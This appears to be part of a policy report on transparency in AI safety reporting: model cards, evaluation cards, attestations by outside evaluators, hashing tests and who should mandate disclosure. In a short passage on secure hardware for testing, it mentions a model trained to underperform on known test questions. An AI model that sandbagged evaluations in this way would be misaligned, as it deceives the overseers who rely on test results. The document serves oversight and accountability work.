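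The case for model cards includes a survey of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 376 had some safety content and 106 had an acceptable-use policy. The safety figure is probably too high, because the survey searched for keywords, which can appear in a card that contains no safety information. Its keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include words beginning with "capabilit", so the survey could count a card as covering weapons because it mentions a model's reasoning capabilities.

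The completed card would be better evidence because it records the size of the test set, the judge, the date and whether the code is available, and because anyone can download the model and repeat the test. But the developer still fills in the card, and Chae and colleagues concede that developers have reasons to disclose selectively.

The third proposal is *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, a note that METR published in June 2025. METR describes it as covering areas for risk transparency and specific technical questions that a developer could answer. Questions are useful to a drafter because it is easy to see when a paragraph doesn't answer them. A company can write about its commitment to safety under the heading "internal use", but the same paragraph would clearly not answer "On what date did staff first use this model, and with which safeguards?" Readers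 still can't tell from a list of questions whether a company answered them honestly.

Checking whether a published result is right requires repeating the test or inspecting the evidence, which rarely happens. *Evaluation Cards* covers 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and for 98.2 percent of them only one party had published a score. Several organisations reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 51.9 percent of those groups the scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold. Different settings or chance could explain many of the differences, so they don't prove that anyone misreported, but they show that a score from one source is often a poor guide to what another tester would find.

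### Objections and replies

Some of the secrecy protects trade secrets. Mamirov and colleagues note that a detailed report can reveal a company's training methods, data sources or architecture. Often the developer can give a range instead of an exact figure. The safety card has three bands for training computation, with boundaries at 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which are also the thresholds in European and Californian law. Ticking a band shows legislators which rules are likely to apply but reveals very little to rivals. To be informative, the bands have to be narrower than the top one on the EU's data form. Ranges don't work for methods, such as a filter's design or the prompts that drew out a dangerous ability, so an outsider has to inspect the details of those.

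A report can also help attackers by giving them a missing step or drawing their attention to a danger they had not considered. McCaslin and colleagues would withhold detailed information on acquiring weapons, on critical parts of an attack and on little-known properties of particular pathogens. In a sample question about modifying a pathogen, they disclose the four things an answer must include and that the question is of about average difficulty, but they leave out the pathogen's name and the roughly 600 words of procedure. Most of what current reports lack, such as the number of questions in a test and the qualifications of its graders, would not help an attacker.

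Weaknesses in safeguards are harder to report because the findings that help defenders most also help attackers most. Larch's developer publishes the success rate of the worst type of attack but doesn't name the type. It can warn its business customers privately, then name the type in the log once it has fixed the problem. If it never names the type, readers have reason to suspect that the fix failed or that the company used security as an excuse.

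Publishing a test can spoil it for later models, so a developer may prefer to publish only a few questions, as ARC Prize does with its games. Before using the test, the developer can also publish a *hash* of the whole test, which is a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file is altered even slightly. An outsider who later sees the questions can use the hash to confirm that the developer didn't swap them after seeing the results.

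*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes special hardware that would run a test while hiding the model's weights from the tester and the questions from the developer, so both would learn only the result. A developer that can't see the questions can't train its model to underperform on them. Researchers have built a prototype with existing secure-computing technology, but a drafter can't yet rely on this method for a frontier model. The device also wouldn't detect a wrong answer key, so somebody still has to read the questions.

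McCaslin and colleagues accept that companies test models and write reports on tight commercial schedules, which also make errors more likely. Staff may reasonably say they have no time for a fuller report. But when McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for STREAM's criteria, many needed only a few sentences. They also supply a three-page template, and outside evaluators can fill in the fields they know best.

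Testing software could export much of the missing information automatically, because it needs that information to run the tests. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The limit on the length of an answer was missing from 95.6 percent, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 93.9 percent. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' results included none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' results included them only 16.6 percent of the time. Lack of time is a poor explanation for leaving out the length limit and temperature, but a drafter who hasn't had time for an expert study or outside review can mark it as "pending" with a date.

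Lawyers have reason to worry about precise safety claims as well as copyright suits, because a court could find any such claim misleading. But vague reassurance carries legal risk too, and California has sued OpenAI over statements about the safety of its testing. Concealing a problem can also make the harm much worse. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, while patients kept taking it, before withdrawing the drug. A lawmaker who wants candid reports could provide that promptly and accurately disclosing a fault is not in itself proof of negligence. That protection shouldn't cover the harm the fault causes, or companies could escape liability by publishing a warning.

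A related fear is that the most open company will attract the most criticism. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children about two and a half to four times as often.

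That is a serious failure, but only OpenAI can be blamed for it, because other makers of such classifiers publish no cards, and their classifiers may be better or worse. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, credit OpenAI with revealing the disparity and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also say that greater transparency reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. Journalists can make the comparison fairer by printing "not disclosed" beside each competitor that published nothing. A rule requiring the same figures from every company would remove most of the disadvantage of publishing them.

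Finally, a fuller report would be longer, and people don't read the existing ones. Chae and colleagues cite research on nutrition labels and privacy notices which found that mandatory disclosures often fail to inform people and can displace more useful information. They respond that model cards are for technically capable readers, but that doesn't help a parent or a legislator. The layered format is a better answer because it lets most people stop after two pages.

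There is still little evidence that layered reports work. *Evaluation Cards* reports interviews with 12 specialists and policy staff, who were generally positive. One called the time saved by the cards "huge", but the team has not yet run its planned usability study. A short summary also gives whoever drafts it more control over what readers notice, so someone outside the communications department should check it against the claims table before publication, looking especially for bad results it leaves out.

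### Attestation for withheld details

Several of these replies depend on an outside body seeing details withheld from the public. An *attestation* is a signed statement by that body that it has seen and checked them. Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for leaving out a sensitive detail if its report includes an attestation, for example from a government AI institute.

For the imaginary Larch test, an attestation might read:

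> We read all 400 emails and reran 100 that we chose at random. The published samples are typical. We have also seen the name of the worst type of attack, and agree that publishing it and the 392 unpublished emails now would help attackers. We did not check how the developer trained the model or whether the test resembles real attacks. The developer paid our costs and could not edit this statement.

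The statement is useful because it specifies what the evaluator saw and did, and what it did not check. A reader would learn almost nothing from "An independent expert reviewed our methodology."

A reader who relies on an attestation must still trust the evaluator. The evaluator may be mistaken or may depend on the developer for future work, and it sees only what the developer chooses to show. If Larch's developer had run the test three times and handed over only the best run, the evaluator could have confirmed every detail and still endorsed a misleading result. The evaluator's own rerun of 100 emails offers some protection, but 4 successes in 100 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10 percent.

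An evaluator that receives the test plan before testing starts can detect selective results by asking about any planned run missing from the report. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for every benchmark in the collection. The attestation should also list any material the evaluator asked for and didn't get.

A digital signature can prove only who issued a result and that nobody has altered it since. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that evaluation services from three cloud vendors, including Amazon and Google, don't sign their results cryptographically. A regulator who receives an unsigned result has to trust the developer to report honestly and completely. A signature would reveal a changed score, but the developer could still choose an easy test or leave out a bad result.

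Developers should use attestations sparingly, for a few dangerous questions, so that the public can still judge the rest of the evidence. When they cover most of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study did, readers have to take the evaluator's word for the conclusion. After its first assessment of four companies, METR called for clearer standards for what assessors and the public should see. Without such standards, each company negotiates its own terms and can look for an evaluator that asks for less.

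### Who has to act

A developer can make many of the changes at its next release without anyone's permission. It can print the number of questions and the margin of error beside each score, export the test settings, put declines in the summary, mark untested areas and keep old versions of the report online. It can also print outside assessments in full if the assessors agree. Most of this takes hours or days of staff time and reveals nothing a rival could use, though it might embarrass the company.

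Companies are unlikely to make other changes without a rule. Common names for the rows help readers only if every company uses them. The first company to disclose its data sources could face lawsuits, and the first to publish figures on failures could make its product look worse than competitors that publish none. Mamirov and colleagues suggest a core of 20 to 30 fields, published in a format that software can read. They prefer this to a worldwide standard, which they think would take too long and might require only as much as everyone would accept.

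The market doesn't seem to be producing better reports on its own. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and the amount of safety and governance information in its card, with popularity explaining less than 1 percent of the variation. The study's keyword counts are a crude measure, but some pattern should have shown up if users were rewarding good documentation. Organizations other than governments could also set rules. Hugging Face could require certain fields before it lists a model, and a hospital group could require them in its purchasing contracts.

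Some information needs both a rule and a trusted outside body to check it. Nobody else can confirm what is in a withheld test, when staff began using an unreleased model, or whether the developer ran tests that it didn't report. Companies' voluntary policies don't provide this check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 50 percent on outside replication because the company promised to publish key evaluation materials, with sensitive information removed, but didn't require anyone to replicate the results.

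Whoever commissions the outside body should settle the terms before testing begins. The contract should give the outside body the test plan, the right to rerun a random sample, and control over the wording of its statement. The developer can keep the right to remove secrets on a defined list, but should mark each removal in the text. If the developer ends the work early, the outside body should be free to say so.
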